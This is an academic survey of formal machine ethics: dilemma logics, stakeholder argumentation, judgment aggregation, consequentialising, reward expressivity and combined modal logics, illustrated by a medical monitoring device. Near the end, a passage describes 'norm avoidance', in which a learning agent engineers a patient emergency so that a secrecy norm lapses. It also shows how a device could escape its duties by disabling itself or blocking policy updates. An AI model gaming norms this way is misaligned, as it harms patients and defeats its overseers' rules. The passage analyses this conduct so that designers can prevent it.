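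Another of these nets shows how one agent can put another in a conflict. Agent C proposes a time for a meeting. Agent A wants to go to the gym then, but tells B and C that it has a class. C proposes a second time, which does not suit B. Meanwhile, A tells B the truth. B must either accept an inconvenient time or tell C about the gym, which would betray A's privacy. B had no part in the lie, and would not have faced this choice if A had told C the truth or kept it from B.

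### Dilemmas that depend on what others do

*Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* (Pavel Naumov and Rui-Jie Yew, 2021) defines dilemmas by what agents can bring about. In a strategic game, each agent chooses an action, and the combination of actions determines the outcome. An agent or group faces a dilemma between several statements if it must consciously choose which of them will be true.

Suppose a nurse also knows about the sweets, and she and the device can each tell the physician.

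| | Nurse tells | Nurse stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Device tells | The secret is out | The secret is out |
| Device stays silent | The secret is out | The risk goes unreported |

Together, the device and the nurse have to choose between "the secret is out" and "the risk goes unreported", since no combination of their actions avoids both. Neither faces this dilemma individually. Each can make sure that the secret comes out, but cannot make sure that the risk goes unreported, because the other may tell. If the nurse did not know about the sweets, the device would face the dilemma alone, with the same rules, values and actions as before.

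Naumov and Yew cover games with perfect and imperfect information. This matters because the choice has to be conscious, and an agent that doesn't know which action leads to which result can cause either result without choosing between them. They also consider a limit on sacrifice. The nurse could perhaps keep the secret and protect the patient by sitting at the bedside all night. Whether she still faces a dilemma depends on how much we may ask of her.

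"Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games" introduces a logical operator for dilemmas, in which an agent must choose which of several statements will be true. The paper proves that this operator cannot be defined using an earlier operator for blame, which is based on whether an agent could have prevented an outcome, so a designer who wants to represent both dilemmas and blame needs both operators. Its main result is a complete set of axioms for dilemmas with a limit on sacrifice in games with perfect information, which means that every valid principle about such dilemmas is provable. The definition does not require the statements to be ethical and also covers a guest who must take either tea or coffee, so the modeller has to pick statements that matter morally.

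### A council of stakeholders

In *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) propose a device component that combines stakeholders' views when they disagree. Each stakeholder supplies norms in advance, and the component chains these into arguments that can attack one another. Some norms create obligations, others permit exceptions, and *constitutive* norms classify facts ("this counts as that"). Facts, classifications and permissions take precedence over obligations.

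In the main example, a company registered in Norway has made a smart speaker. The speaker collects its users' data and picks up signs of a grave danger to society.

| Stakeholder | Norms |
|---|---|
| The law | A manufacturer's device must comply with the law. A company doing business in Norway must comply with the GDPR, the European data protection regulation. |
| The users | A device that collects data must protect privacy. A device that finds a grave threat must report it. |
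| The manufacturer | A device that finds a grave threat must collect data without permission. Registration in Norway counts as doing business there. |

Liao and colleagues also specify which obligations conflict. In their model, collecting data without permission conflicts with protecting privacy, the GDPR and obeying the law. Protecting privacy conflicts with reporting the threat and, somewhat oddly, with obeying the law. The advisor then looks for agreement at four levels, moving to the next level only if a conflict remains.

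| Level | What the advisor does | Obligations that can stand together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Considers each stakeholder separately | Law: obey the law. Users: protect privacy. Manufacturer: collect data |
| 2 | Puts all their arguments in one graph | Collect data and report; *or* protect privacy |
| 3 | Also builds arguments from several stakeholders' norms | Obey the law, follow the GDPR and report; *or* collect data and report; *or* follow the GDPR and protect privacy |
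| 4 | Ranks the stakeholders for this situation | Obey the law, follow the GDPR and report |

The third level can produce arguments that no single stakeholder could make. Here the manufacturer's norm establishes that the company does business in Norway, and the law's norm then requires the company to follow the GDPR. This worsens the conflict by increasing the number of options from two to three. In a variant of the example, the law permits companies doing business in Norway not to protect privacy. Combining the norms then yields a permission that defeats the arguments for privacy and for collecting data, leaving only the option to obey the law and report.

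At the fourth level, the advisor has its own norms about which stakeholder prevails. The law outranks the manufacturer if the device collects data, and it outranks the users if there is a grave threat. Without such a threat, the users outrank the law. In this case, the law's argument defeats the arguments for privacy and for collecting data. The privacy argument was the only one against reporting the threat, so the speaker obeys the law, follows the GDPR and reports the threat.

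At the first level, no stakeholder recommends reporting. The users have a norm that requires it, but their privacy norm defeats it because Liao and colleagues let privacy count against reporting and not the reverse. If each counted against the other, the users would be undecided from the start. The list of conflicts, which all the stakeholders have to share, can therefore affect the result as much as the norms do.

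They also have to accept the ranking at the fourth level, which Liao and colleagues take as given. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) describes an earlier version of the system that ranks values instead of stakeholders. In its example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana, and the law requires it to alert the police. The family wants the house to tell only the parents, and the manufacturer doesn't want the house to report customers. The arguments form two extensions, one for calling the police and one against. The ranking puts legality first and health last.

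Whether this ranking settles the conflict depends on how the house compares the two sets of values. Under one method, the house prefers a set if, for each value in the other set, it contains one that ranks at least as high. The set containing legality is then preferred, so the house calls the police even though two of the three stakeholders are against it. Under another method, the house prefers a set if the other set contains a value that nothing in the first ranks below. Both sets contain health, the lowest value of all, so both meet this condition and they tie.

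### Putting it to a vote

Both versions explicitly reject majority rule, but many groups would see it as the fairest way to settle a disagreement among equals. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* (Frasheri, Struhar et al., 2022) distinguishes hierarchies, in which agents must comply with those above them, from groups of peers whose views have equal weight. Its framework does not prescribe how peers should combine conflicting ethical views.

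Suppose the patient, the physician and the hospital vote on three statements about the monitoring case. They all accept that the device should report if and only if the patient is at risk and this risk overrides privacy.

| | The patient is at risk | The risk overrides privacy | The device should report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | No | Yes | No |
| Physician | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hospital | Yes | No | No |
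| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority is inconsistent even though each of the three is consistent, because it accepts both reasons for reporting but rejects the report. The same problem arises in courts with several judges, where legal scholars call it the doctrinal paradox.

Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), proved that replacing majority voting with a different rule does not help if the rule has to meet all of these conditions:

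- It works for every combination of individual judgements, provided that each person is consistent and has a view on every statement.
- The collective judgement is also consistent and covers every statement.
- Everyone's vote counts equally.
- The rule decides each statement only by the votes on that statement, and in the same way for all statements, including negations.

The theorem applies whenever the group judges at least two independent statements and their conjunction, as it does here.

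The last condition is the strongest. Suppose the group accepts a statement only if all three members accept it, and otherwise accepts its negation. The outcome is always consistent, because everyone accepts the report exactly when everyone accepts both reasons for it. This rule counts everyone's vote equally but treats "yes" and "no" differently, so the theorem does not exclude it. In the monitoring case, the patient's vote alone would lead the group to conclude that the patient is not at risk, and any one of the three could block a report.

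This solution fails if the group also votes on the principle that links the report to the two reasons. Suppose the hospital sees no risk but wants the device to report anyway, to keep its records complete, and therefore rejects the principle. The patient sees no risk, opposes the report and accepts the principle. Whatever the physician thinks, the group rejects the claim that there is a risk, the report and the principle. But if there is no risk and the device should not report, both sides of the principle's "if and only if" are false, so the principle holds and the group has contradicted itself by rejecting it.

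Franz Dietrich and Christian List (2007), and independently Elad Dokow and Ron Holzman, showed that such failures are unavoidable when the statements are linked closely enough, as these four are. They kept List and Pettit's first two conditions and also required the rule to follow unanimous votes and to decide each statement only by the votes on it. They did not require it to treat all statements the same way. The only rules that meet these conditions are dictatorships, in which the collective judgement is always that of one particular person.

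These results rule out a collective ethics only if the group must decide each statement separately, hold a consistent view on every statement, and cope with any disagreement. A group can give up one of these requirements, and in the monitoring case the outcome depends on which one. If the group votes only on the two reasons and derives the conclusion, the device reports, although two of the three agents oppose this. If it votes only on the report, the device does not report, and the group has no agreed reason to give the physician. If it accepts or rejects a statement only when all three agents agree, it has no view on either reason or on the report.

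Voting on the reasons seems best for a device that has to explain its decisions, but it gives people an incentive to lie. The patient believes that a real risk would override privacy, but if the patient votes "no" on this statement, a majority rejects it and the device keeps the secret.

The Jiminy advisor avoids the theorems because it does not decide statements one by one. It accepts or rejects an obligation based on the arguments for and against it, which may rest on other statements. Its ranking of stakeholders gives one of them considerable power, but less than a dictator's, because the law outranks the users only if there is a grave threat.

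A group can also try to change its members' minds before it votes. The patient and the physician disagree only about the facts. If a blood test convinces the patient that there is a risk, the patient's own view of privacy implies that the device should report. Two of the three then favour reporting, and the majority's judgments are consistent.

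## Whether every moral theory can be written as a ranking or a reward

Once a group has settled its disagreements, it could record the result by ranking the device's options from best to worst and having the device take the top one. Some philosophers think every plausible moral theory can be written as such a ranking. If so, designers would not need to represent duties, exceptions and values separately. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, rests on the stronger assumption that the ranking comes from adding up these rewards.

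### Turning duties into consequences

*Consequentialism* is the view that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome. It seems to conflict with theories that forbid certain acts whatever their results. In 1993 James Dreier described a way to remove the conflict by counting whatever features are relevant under a theory among the consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. Philosophers call this *consequentialising* the theory.

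For a ranking of outcomes to represent every moral theory, the outcome of an act must include everything that would be the case if the agent performed it, including the act itself. "The device told the physician against the patient's wish" is then part of the outcome of telling. The general procedure in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* is to rank the outcome of every act the theory permits above the outcome of every available alternative it forbids. The ranking then matches the theory's verdicts because the modeller built it from them.

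Whether an act is right often depends on who performs it. Suppose two other devices will each reveal a secret unless this device reveals its own patient's secret. Someone may think this device should still keep the secret. A single ranking for all agents does not easily give this result, because two broken confidences are worse than one. Consequentialisers therefore give each agent its own ranking, in which its own breach is worse than two breaches by others. For an absolute ban on lying, S. A. Schroeder suggests in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* that each agent assign infinite disvalue to her own lies. But when the agent is uncertain, an act with a one-in-a-million chance of being a lie also has infinite expected disvalue, so the calculation no longer favours it over a certain lie.

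Dreier holds that every plausible moral theory has a consequentialist counterpart that gives the same verdicts in every possible world. He concludes that the two are the same theory in different notation, like a temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Douglas Portmore is motivated instead by an idea he finds compelling in Daily Nous' *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, that agents should rank the worlds they could bring about and then bring about the highest-ranked one. Seth Lazar's motive is practical and closest to an engineer's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he consequentialises his own non-consequentialist theory so that he can apply decision theory to it when agents lack information.

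### Three things a ranking cannot do

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that some familiar theories have no consequentialist counterpart. He models a choice as an agent and a finite set of possible worlds, one for each available act. A moral theory picks out the permitted worlds in each set. A ranking is *complete* if it compares every two worlds, and *transitive* if, whenever *x* is at least as good as *y* and *y* at least as good as *z*, *x* is at least as good as *z*. A theory counts as consequentialist if there is exactly one complete and transitive ranking whose top worlds are always the permitted ones. Brown proves that this is equivalent to three conditions:

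- *No moral dilemmas.* In every choice, the theory permits at least one option.
- *Agent neutrality.* If two agents face the same set of worlds, the theory permits them the same options.
- *Dominance.* If the theory permits *x* and forbids *y* in one choice, it never permits *y* in a choice where *x* is available.

The first condition is the easiest to prove. We can go down the list of options, comparing each one with the best so far and keeping the better of the two, or either if they tie. Every comparison has a result because the ranking is complete, and the option left at the end is at least as good as all the others because the ranking is transitive. So there is always a best option, and "do the best" permits it.

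For the device, telling may rank above silence, below it or level with it. If they are level, the device may do either. No ranking makes both options wrong or both obligatory, so anyone who considers the patient's secret a genuine dilemma cannot express this view as "do the best". Adding detail to the outcomes does not help, because the proof holds however the modeller describes them. But the proof requires a finite list of options. With infinitely many, every option can be wrong even for a utilitarian. For example, if God offers to make total happiness equal to whatever number an agent names, every number is worse than some larger one.

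Agent neutrality rules out the separate rankings that protected the device's own patient. One could try to combine them into a single ranking of pairs of worlds and agents. Brown replies that the verdicts never depend on comparisons between pairs with different agents, so many combined rankings give the same verdicts and none of them is "the good". This seems a fair objection to the claim that everyone ought to maximise the same thing, but it need not worry a designer, who can install a different ranking in each device.

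Some ordinary rules of manners cannot be written as a single ranking of the options. *What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List, 2017) uses an example by Amartya Sen in which a guest may take any slice of cake except the largest. Offered a large, a medium and a small slice, the guest may take either the medium or the small one. If only the medium and small slices are left, the guest must take the small one, because the medium slice is now the largest. No ranking of the three slices fits both cases, since medium and small would have to tie in the first and small would have to rank higher in the second.

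Brown gives the example of a lenient utilitarian who permits any option with at least 80 per cent of the highest available welfare. If the options are worth 120, 100 and 80, only the first two are permissible. If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the options worth 100 and 80 are permissible. The option worth 80 is therefore wrong in the first choice but permissible in the second, although the option worth 100 is available in both.

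A consequentialiser can answer that "the medium slice when it is the largest" and "the medium slice when it is not" are different outcomes. But if every option can occur in only one situation, some ranking will fit any verdicts that permit at least one option in each situation. Dietrich and List object that such a ranking is just a list of the verdicts. It would not help the device in a situation the modeller had not already judged.

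### Making room for dilemmas

The condition about dilemmas has prompted the most repairs. Suikkanen's *Consequentializing Moral Dilemmas* examines five and shows that each allows for situations in which every option is wrong.

One approach is to set a threshold, so that an act is permissible only if its outcome is good enough. If telling and staying silent both fall below the threshold, both are wrong. Suikkanen imagines that you have been tricked into pressing a button. If you let go, Timothy breaks his arm, and if you keep pressing, five billion people die. Breaking someone's arm is normally impermissible, so both outcomes fall below the threshold, yet you should obviously let go. Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem, since there can always be one outcome just below it and another far below.

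Another repair is to drop completeness and leave telling and silence unranked. The result depends on what "best" means. If the best option must be at least as good as every alternative, neither qualifies and both are wrong. If an option counts as best when no alternative is better, both qualify and both are permissible. Brown prefers the second meaning. For example, a guide who has promised to show a visitor an unsurpassed sight keeps the promise by going to Salisbury Cathedral, as long as no sight is more impressive, even if nobody can say how the cathedral compares with Stonehenge. On this meaning, a finite list of options always contains a permissible one, so the dilemma disappears again.

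The first meaning keeps the dilemma but can produce too many dilemmas. Suppose the values of keeping promises and preventing pain are incomparable. You have promised to meet a friend at a café, and a demon announces that your friend will suffer twenty years of agony if you do. Both options would then be wrong, but few people would hesitate to break the promise. The modeller could limit incomparability to cases where the stakes are close, but would then have to decide how close they must be.

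The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions a cyclic ranking, in which *A* beats *B*, *B* beats *C* and *C* beats *A*, so each option loses to another. This gives up transitivity and needs at least three options, so it cannot represent a device that can only tell or stay silent. Portmore's proposal works with two options because it lets the ranking depend on what the agent actually does. If the device tells, silence would have been better, and if it stays silent, telling would have been better. This makes sense for a couple deciding whether to have a child, because the child's preferences would count only if it existed. Suikkanen points out that the choice has no such effect when someone has promised to phone two people at the same time. It has none in the device's case either.

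Suikkanen concludes that these methods either find dilemmas in the wrong places or need assumptions supported only by our prior judgements about which cases are dilemmas. That is a serious objection if the ranking was supposed to explain those judgements. A programmer who only wants to reproduce them can accept it, but the ranking then no longer determines the verdict by itself. The threshold has a practical advantage over incomparability because it can classify both options as wrong while still ranking one as the lesser wrong. A device that has to act needs that ranking to choose between them.

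### Ranking reasons instead of outcomes

Dietrich and List propose a richer format with two parts. The first specifies which properties of the options matter in each context. The second is a *weighing relation*, which specifies which sets of properties outweigh or tie with which others. If *N*(*x*, *K*) is the set of relevant properties that option *x* has in context *K*, then

*x* is permissible in *K* if and only if *N*(*x*, *K*) outweighs or ties with *N*(*y*, *K*) for every available option *y*.

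In the cake example, the only property that matters is being polite, which here means not being the largest slice available. The medium slice has this property when the large slice is available and loses it when the large slice is gone. A single weighing relation that puts polite above impolite gives both verdicts.

The same method can represent choices that form a cycle. A health service might prefer saving 10,000 people from a considerable impairment to curing one young person of a terminal illness, and prefer saving billions from a very slight impairment to saving the 10,000, because total welfare is greater each time. But it might still choose to cure the young person over helping the billions, because it judges that letting the young person die to prevent very slight impairments would be disrespectful. Dietrich and List add the property "disrespectful", which helping the billions has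 only when curing the young person is an alternative. Their weighing relation ranks every disrespectful option below all options that are not disrespectful, and otherwise ranks options by total welfare. This relation is transitive even though the three choices form a cycle.

The format can also represent dilemmas. Suppose the properties that matter are "breaks a confidence" and "conceals a risk", and the theory permits only options that have neither. In the weighing relation, the empty set then outweighs or ties with every set, and no other set outweighs or ties with anything, even itself. Telling breaks a confidence and silence conceals a risk, so both are wrong, and the model identifies why. If the patient agrees to the report, telling has neither property and is permissible.

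Agents can share a weighing relation and still have different duties. In an example by Bernard Williams, an army captain is about to kill ten people but will spare nine if Jim kills the tenth. Dietrich and List use two kinds of property, the number of deaths and whether the person choosing does the killing, and give the second priority. The option "the captain kills ten" involves killing by the person choosing when that person is the captain, but not when it is Jim. The theory therefore forbids the captain from killing the ten and forbids Jim from killing one person to save the other nine.

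This generality also has a drawback. If the modeller may use any property, including "being option *x* in context *K*", every possible set of verdicts has a representation of this kind, and again the representation may merely list the verdicts. Dehais and Pasquier's definition of conflict was general for a similar reason, because the modeller could make any proposition crucial. To learn anything from the format, the modeller has to restrict it to properties that somebody could seriously offer as a reason.

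Two theories can also agree on every verdict but differ in which properties matter. Suppose two devices each tell the physician when the patient is in danger and otherwise stay silent. The relevant property for the first device is whether an action is best for the patient, and for the second it is whether the contract requires the action. In every situation in the model, the contract requires exactly what is best for the patient, so the same ranking of outcomes fits both devices. But the correct explanation of why a report was sent differs between them. The devices would also act differently if the hospital signed a new contract that required reports on everyone for billing purposes.

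Two moral theories can give the same verdicts in every possible situation. Dietrich and List show this for ethical egoism, the view that everyone should pursue their own interests. In one version, Ann's welfare matters when Ann chooses, and Bob's matters when Bob chooses. In the other, the same property, the chooser's own welfare, matters for everyone. Dreier would say that these versions do not differ, while Portmore holds that a moral theory must also specify what makes acts right. Dreier's view may be good enough for a device that only has to act, but a device that has to justify its actions also needs the reasons, which the verdicts do not determine.

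### Several rewards at once

Engineers usually express goals as numbers, which imposes further limits. A *vector reward* gives each option one number per objective. A *weighted sum* multiplies each number by its objective's weight, or importance, and adds the results. Suppose the device can send the physician the patient's whole conversation, only a blood sugar reading, or nothing. Let *w*, between 0 and 1, be the weight of health, and 1 − *w* the weight of privacy.

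| | Health | Privacy | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 10 | 0 | 10*w* |
| Nothing | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − *w*) |
| One reading | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Sending the whole conversation scores at least 5 when *w* is at least ½, and sending nothing scores at least 5 when *w* is at most ½. The reading always scores 4, so no weighting selects it. Yet neither alternative is better than the reading on both values, and many people would choose the reading because it sacrifices neither. A rule that maximises the smaller of the two payoffs selects it. If the reading were worth (6, 6), any weight between 0.4 and 0.6 would also select it.

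A defender of weighted sums could point out that tossing a coin between the two extremes gives (5, 5) on average, which beats (4, 4) on both counts. That is a good argument when gains and losses add up over many decisions, but in a single decision the patient gets either full disclosure or no help, not the average.

A *lexicographic order*, like the levels of values in Grandi and colleagues' planning framework, uses a less important objective only to break ties. It doesn't select the reading either, because the device sends the whole conversation if health comes first and nothing if privacy comes first. A weighted sum can sometimes imitate this order. If health payoffs are whole numbers and privacy payoffs run from 0 to 10, weights of 11 on health and 1 on privacy are enough. But if health can improve by arbitrarily small amounts, no finite weight will do. With a weight of 1,000 on health,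 for example, an improvement of 0.001 is worth 1 point, and ten points of privacy outweigh it.

### What a reward cannot express

In reinforcement learning, the standard model of an environment is a *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent is in some state and chooses an action, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and that action. A *Markov reward* assigns each step a number that doesn't depend on earlier steps. The agent looks for a *policy*, a choice of action for every state, with the highest expected total reward, where later rewards usually count for less.

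David Abel and colleagues asked in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) which tasks a designer can convey with a Markov reward. They considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of possible courses of events. For each kind, they proved that there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward works. They also gave efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward if one exists and report when none does.

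A small example shows how this can happen. The device looks after two patients in similar circumstances and decides first about one, then about the other. The hospital accepts either practice, telling or silence, as long as the device treats both patients alike. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the rewards for the two decisions. If both uniform policies are to be best, they must have the same total, *M*:

*r*₁(tell) + *r*₂(tell) = *M* and *r*₁(silent) + *r*₂(silent) = *M*.

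Adding these and regrouping the terms gives

[*r*₁(tell) + *r*₂(silent)] + [*r*₁(silent) + *r*₂(tell)] = 2*M*.

The brackets contain the totals of the two policies that treat the patients differently. These totals add up to 2*M*, so at least one is *M* or more, and the agent has no reason to avoid that policy. So no reward makes the two fair policies the only best ones.

The designer can fix this by including the device's first decision in the second state, so that the reward can penalise unequal treatment. This resembles redescribing the slices of cake. But the number of states grows quickly as more of the past becomes relevant, and the designer has to know in advance which parts will matter.

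Skalse and Abate's *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives conditions for when a Markov reward can express tasks in three classes. They find that it cannot express most of the tasks in each class.

*Multi-objective* tasks combine several rewards, and the arithmetic above shows that one such task cannot be written as a single reward. Suppose telling earns a point for health, silence earns a point for privacy, and the device should make the smaller of the two totals as large as possible. The mixed policies are then best and the uniform ones are not, but under a single reward the two mixed policies must together earn the same total as the two uniform ones.

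*Risk-sensitive* tasks require caution. An agent that maximises expected reward is indifferent between a certain total of 5 and an even chance of 0 or 10. Caution about totals depends on what the agent has already gained, which a Markov reward reflects only if the state records it.

*Modal* tasks concern what could happen as well as what does. An example is the requirement that the patient always be able to stop a report, even if the patient never does. Two devices might send exactly the same messages even though only one has a working stop button.

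### Adding norms to a learning agent

These results describe what a reward can express. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, ask what its numbers mean. They use metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies concepts such as "right", "good" and "reason" across morality, law and self-interest. They complain that developers commonly let humans train an agent or give it feedback without asking whether that input is suitable.

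Their distinction between *overall* and *contributory* assessments resembles Ross's distinction between what an agent ought to do all things considered and its prima facie obligations. In a learning agent, an action is right overall if it belongs to the best policy. The reward for a single step might represent a reason, or goodness in some respect. But there are several kinds of reasons, and a single reward function provides only one.

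Combining several reasons into one number hides differences between situations, as it did in Boissier and colleagues' trading program. A reward of 3 for telling the physician could be 5 for protecting the patient's health minus 2 for breaking a confidence, or 3 for protecting health when there is no confidence to break. The device owes an apology only in the first situation. A vector reward represents the two situations differently, as (5, −2) and (3, 0), so it passes the test of adequacy for this pair, whereas the sum fails.

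Knoks and Slavkovik also suggest that morality should have a reward function separate from the one for the agent's task, which would let designers say that an action was efficient but wrong. But a reward function labelled moral can still assign unreasonable values. They discuss an early model by Abel and others in which an agent, like HERA's robot, doesn't know whether baking a cake or killing three people is ethical. The agent gets 1 point for baking if baking is ethical and 3 points for killing if killing is ethical, and it can ask a companion first. The best policy is to ask and then act on the answer, so, as Knoks and Slavkovik point out, the model implies that killing three people is sometimes the morally best action.

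Recent designs do more of the moral assessment outside the reward. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) builds on two of them. In AJAR, a judging component assesses how well an action respects a moral value, turns the assessment into a number and combines it with the reward for the task, so the learner still receives a single number. In Norm-Guided Reinforcement Learning, labels on the states show whether the agent has violated a norm, and the agent learns to put compliance before its task, much as in a lexicographic order.

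Alcaraz's system, π-NoCCHIO, adds advisors based on the Jiminy architecture. The advisors use stakeholders' arguments to determine whether a norm, such as a ban on speeding, applies in the present context or an exception defeats it. The agent then learns to follow the norms that apply. Because the arguments are kept separate from the learning, people can read the reasons for a norm while the agent learns how to act in an unfamiliar environment. Writing all the arguments by hand would be laborious, so Alcaraz also developed an algorithm that extracts them from data.

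Exceptions give a learning agent a new way to misbehave, which Alcaraz calls *norm avoidance*: the agent may learn to create the circumstances in which a norm no longer applies instead of complying with it. Suppose the duty of secrecy lapses when the patient is in danger, and the device earns rewards for informative reports. The device could learn to stop reminding the patient about insulin, wait for the danger and then send a report without violating the duty. Alcaraz proposes and tests ways to prevent such behaviour. In this example, the designer would have to record how the danger arose, because otherwise a device that caused the emergency may be in the same state when it sends the report as one that only discovered it.

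## Combining the formalisms in one system

Suppose a device stops reminding a patient about insulin so that it can report the resulting emergency. No single formalism described so far can express everything that is wrong with this. The device had a duty to give the reminders and was able to give them. It stopped giving them before the danger arose, when it had enough information to foresee that danger. The emergency it caused should also not override the patient's request for secrecy. Expressing all of this requires representing obligation, action, time, belief and priority. Logicians have general methods for combining logics, which join some of these notions easily but others only with drawbacks.

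### Fusion

The simplest method is *fusion*. It applies to *normal* modal logics such as standard deontic logic, whose operator means "in every accessible world" and obeys axiom K and necessitation. Suppose we combine O with an operator Know, for "the device knows that". O's relation links each world to the worlds acceptable relative to it, and Know's relation links each world to those the device cannot tell apart from it. A model of the fusion has one set of worlds with both relations. The fusion keeps the axioms of both logics and adds none that link them.

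One operator can occur inside another. For example, O(Know(*r*)) means that the device ought to know about the risk. To check this formula at a world *w*, we go from *w* to every acceptable world, then from each of these to every world the device cannot distinguish from it. The formula is true at *w* if *r* holds in all the worlds reached in the second step.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Combining Logics* (2007), fusion preserves several good properties of the original logics, including completeness (every valid formula is provable) and decidability (a program can determine whether any given formula is valid).

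Fusion can also represent some conflicts if the hospital and the patient each have their own obligation operator, O_h and O_p. O_h(*t*) and O_p(¬*t*) can then both be true, because the worlds acceptable to the hospital need not be acceptable to the patient. Nothing else follows from the conflict. But the fusion does not determine what the device ought to do all things considered. If we add that the device ought to do whatever the hospital requires and whatever the patient requires, we get O(*t*) and O(¬*t*), and axiom D makes them contradictory again. To avoid the contradiction, we need a priority that blocks one of the two requirements, which fusion does not supply.

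Fusion also does not directly cover the logics that allow conflicts within a single source. Goble's P lacks axiom K, so it is not normal, and default rules and input/output norms are not modal operators. Fibring is a more general method, but Sernadas, Rasga and Carnielli (2002) point out in *Modulated Fibring and the Collapsing Problem* that some combinations collapse into one of the two logics even when those logics share no symbols. They propose a modified version that gives finer control.

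### Bridge principles

In a fusion, an obligation can be impossible to fulfil. Suppose the device's battery is flat. In the actual world *w* it sends no alert, and in another world *v* it does. If *v* is the only acceptable world but only *w* is possible from *w*, the device ought to send an alert and cannot. To exclude such cases, a designer has to add the axiom O(*p*) → ◇*p*, where ◇ means "it is possible that".

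Gerhard Schurz calls such an axiom a *bridge principle*, because the same letter occurs both inside and outside the scope of O. He proved that without bridge principles, purely factual premises have only trivial consequences about obligations. In an example Arthur Prior gave in 1960, the premise that tea-drinking is common in England implies that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to learn Latin. This consequence is trivial because the inference stays valid if we replace learning Latin with anything else. In a logic without bridge principles, blood sugar readings alone therefore never give the device a nontrivial duty, so the designer has to supply a norm as well.

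"Ought implies can" is plausible, but it gives the device a way out of its duties. Let *a* be "the device sends an alert".

1. O(*a*) → ◇*a*, by the bridge principle.
2. ¬◇*a*, because the device has let its battery run flat.
3. ¬O(*a*), from lines 1 and 2.

The device no longer has a duty to send the alert, even though it made itself unable to send it. A natural repair is to require only that the device was able to act when the duty arose. The designer must then represent time and add a principle for how long a duty lasts after the ability is lost. The principle that norms bind only those who could know them, O(*p*) → ◇Know(O(*p*)), has the same loophole, because a device that blocks policy updates cannot know its new duties and so does not have them.

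A fusion can produce unwanted conclusions even without a bridge principle, because the rules of each logic now apply to formulas that contain operators from both. Suppose that the patient is at risk and that the device ought to know it, O(Know(*r*)). Only truths can be known, so Know(*r*) → *r* is a theorem. O(*r*) then follows by inheritance, so it ought to be the case that the patient is at risk. Lennart Åqvist described this problem in 1967.

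### What combination costs

Fusion treats time and knowledge as two relations on the same worlds. A *product* makes each world a pair, such as a state of affairs and a moment, and each operator changes one member of the pair while the other stays fixed. This seems natural for time, but it forces new laws on the combined logic. With G for "now and always in future", one of them is

G(Know(*p*)) ↔ Know(G(*p*)).

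If the device will find at every future reading that the patient is safe, then by this law it must already know that the patient will always be safe. It therefore cannot learn anything from the later readings.

Products can also be hard to compute with. S5 is a modal logic whose accessibility relation groups worlds into classes, such as sets of worlds that an agent cannot tell apart, and every world in a class is accessible from every other. The product of two S5 logics has a finite list of axioms and is decidable, meaning that a program can determine whether any given formula is valid. Products of three or more S5 logics have neither property.

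Herzig and Schwarzentruber (2008) used this result in *Properties of logics of individual and group agency* to show that STIT logic with groups is undecidable for three or more agents. The monitoring case has three agents, so we can describe each outcome by three coordinates: what the device, the physician and the patient each do. The physician and the patient together see to whatever remains true under every change to the device's coordinate alone. Each of the product's three operators therefore matches the STIT operator for one pair of agents. A program that could decide every formula about these groups could also decide every formula of the triple product, which is impossible.

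The same paper shows that group STIT has no finite list of axioms for three or more agents. Individual STIT, by contrast, is decidable, but with two or more agents its satisfiability problem is NEXPTIME-complete, so no program can solve all cases in polynomial time.

Allowing fewer groups can avoid undecidability. If every group contains the previous one (the device, then the device and the physician, then all three), the problem is NP-complete, like satisfiability in propositional logic. Khaitovich (2023), in *Fixing Group STIT*, restricts the groups for a similar purpose and also points out that not every set of agents is a collective. This is a fair objection to grouping unrelated agents, but Herzig and Schwarzentruber's proof requires only the three pairs and the group of all three, each of which is plausible in the monitoring case. The patient and the device share a secret, the device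 and the physician share reports, and the patient and the physician plan the treatment.

Rules about "every patient" or "some physician" need the quantifiers of first-order logic, where provability is only *semi-decidable*. A program that goes through all possible proofs will eventually find one if it exists. If none exists, the program may search forever, and there is no general method for deciding when to stop. If the device searches for a proof that its rules forbid a report and finds none after a minute, it cannot treat the report as permitted, because a longer search might find one.

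Undecidability means that no program answers every question correctly. A particular hospital's policy may still be easy to check.

### LogiKEy

*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents LogiKEy, a framework that defines many logics inside one very expressive *host logic*, which avoids building a new system for every combination. The host is classical higher-order logic (HOL), which can quantify over properties and functions as well as individuals. It supports three further layers.

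| Layer | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Host logic | Classical higher-order logic | "For every property of worlds …" |
| Object logics | Logics of obligation, knowledge or action, and their combinations | Standard deontic logic |
| Ethical and legal theories | Norms and principles, written in an object logic | Rules from the GDPR |
| Applications | Particular situations and systems | A smart home that processes personal data |

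A bad result in an application may lead the designer to revise the theory or replace the object logic. Existing software for HOL works at every layer. Theorem provers search for proofs, and the model finder Nitpick searches for situations in which a set of statements is true or a conjecture fails.

The host treats each sentence as a property of worlds, so *t* is the property that a world has if the device tells the physician in it. Let R(*w*, *v*) mean that *v* is acceptable relative to *w*. The usual definition of obligation then becomes a statement in the host logic:

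O(*p*) holds at *w* if and only if, for every world *v*, R(*w*, *v*) → *p*(*v*).

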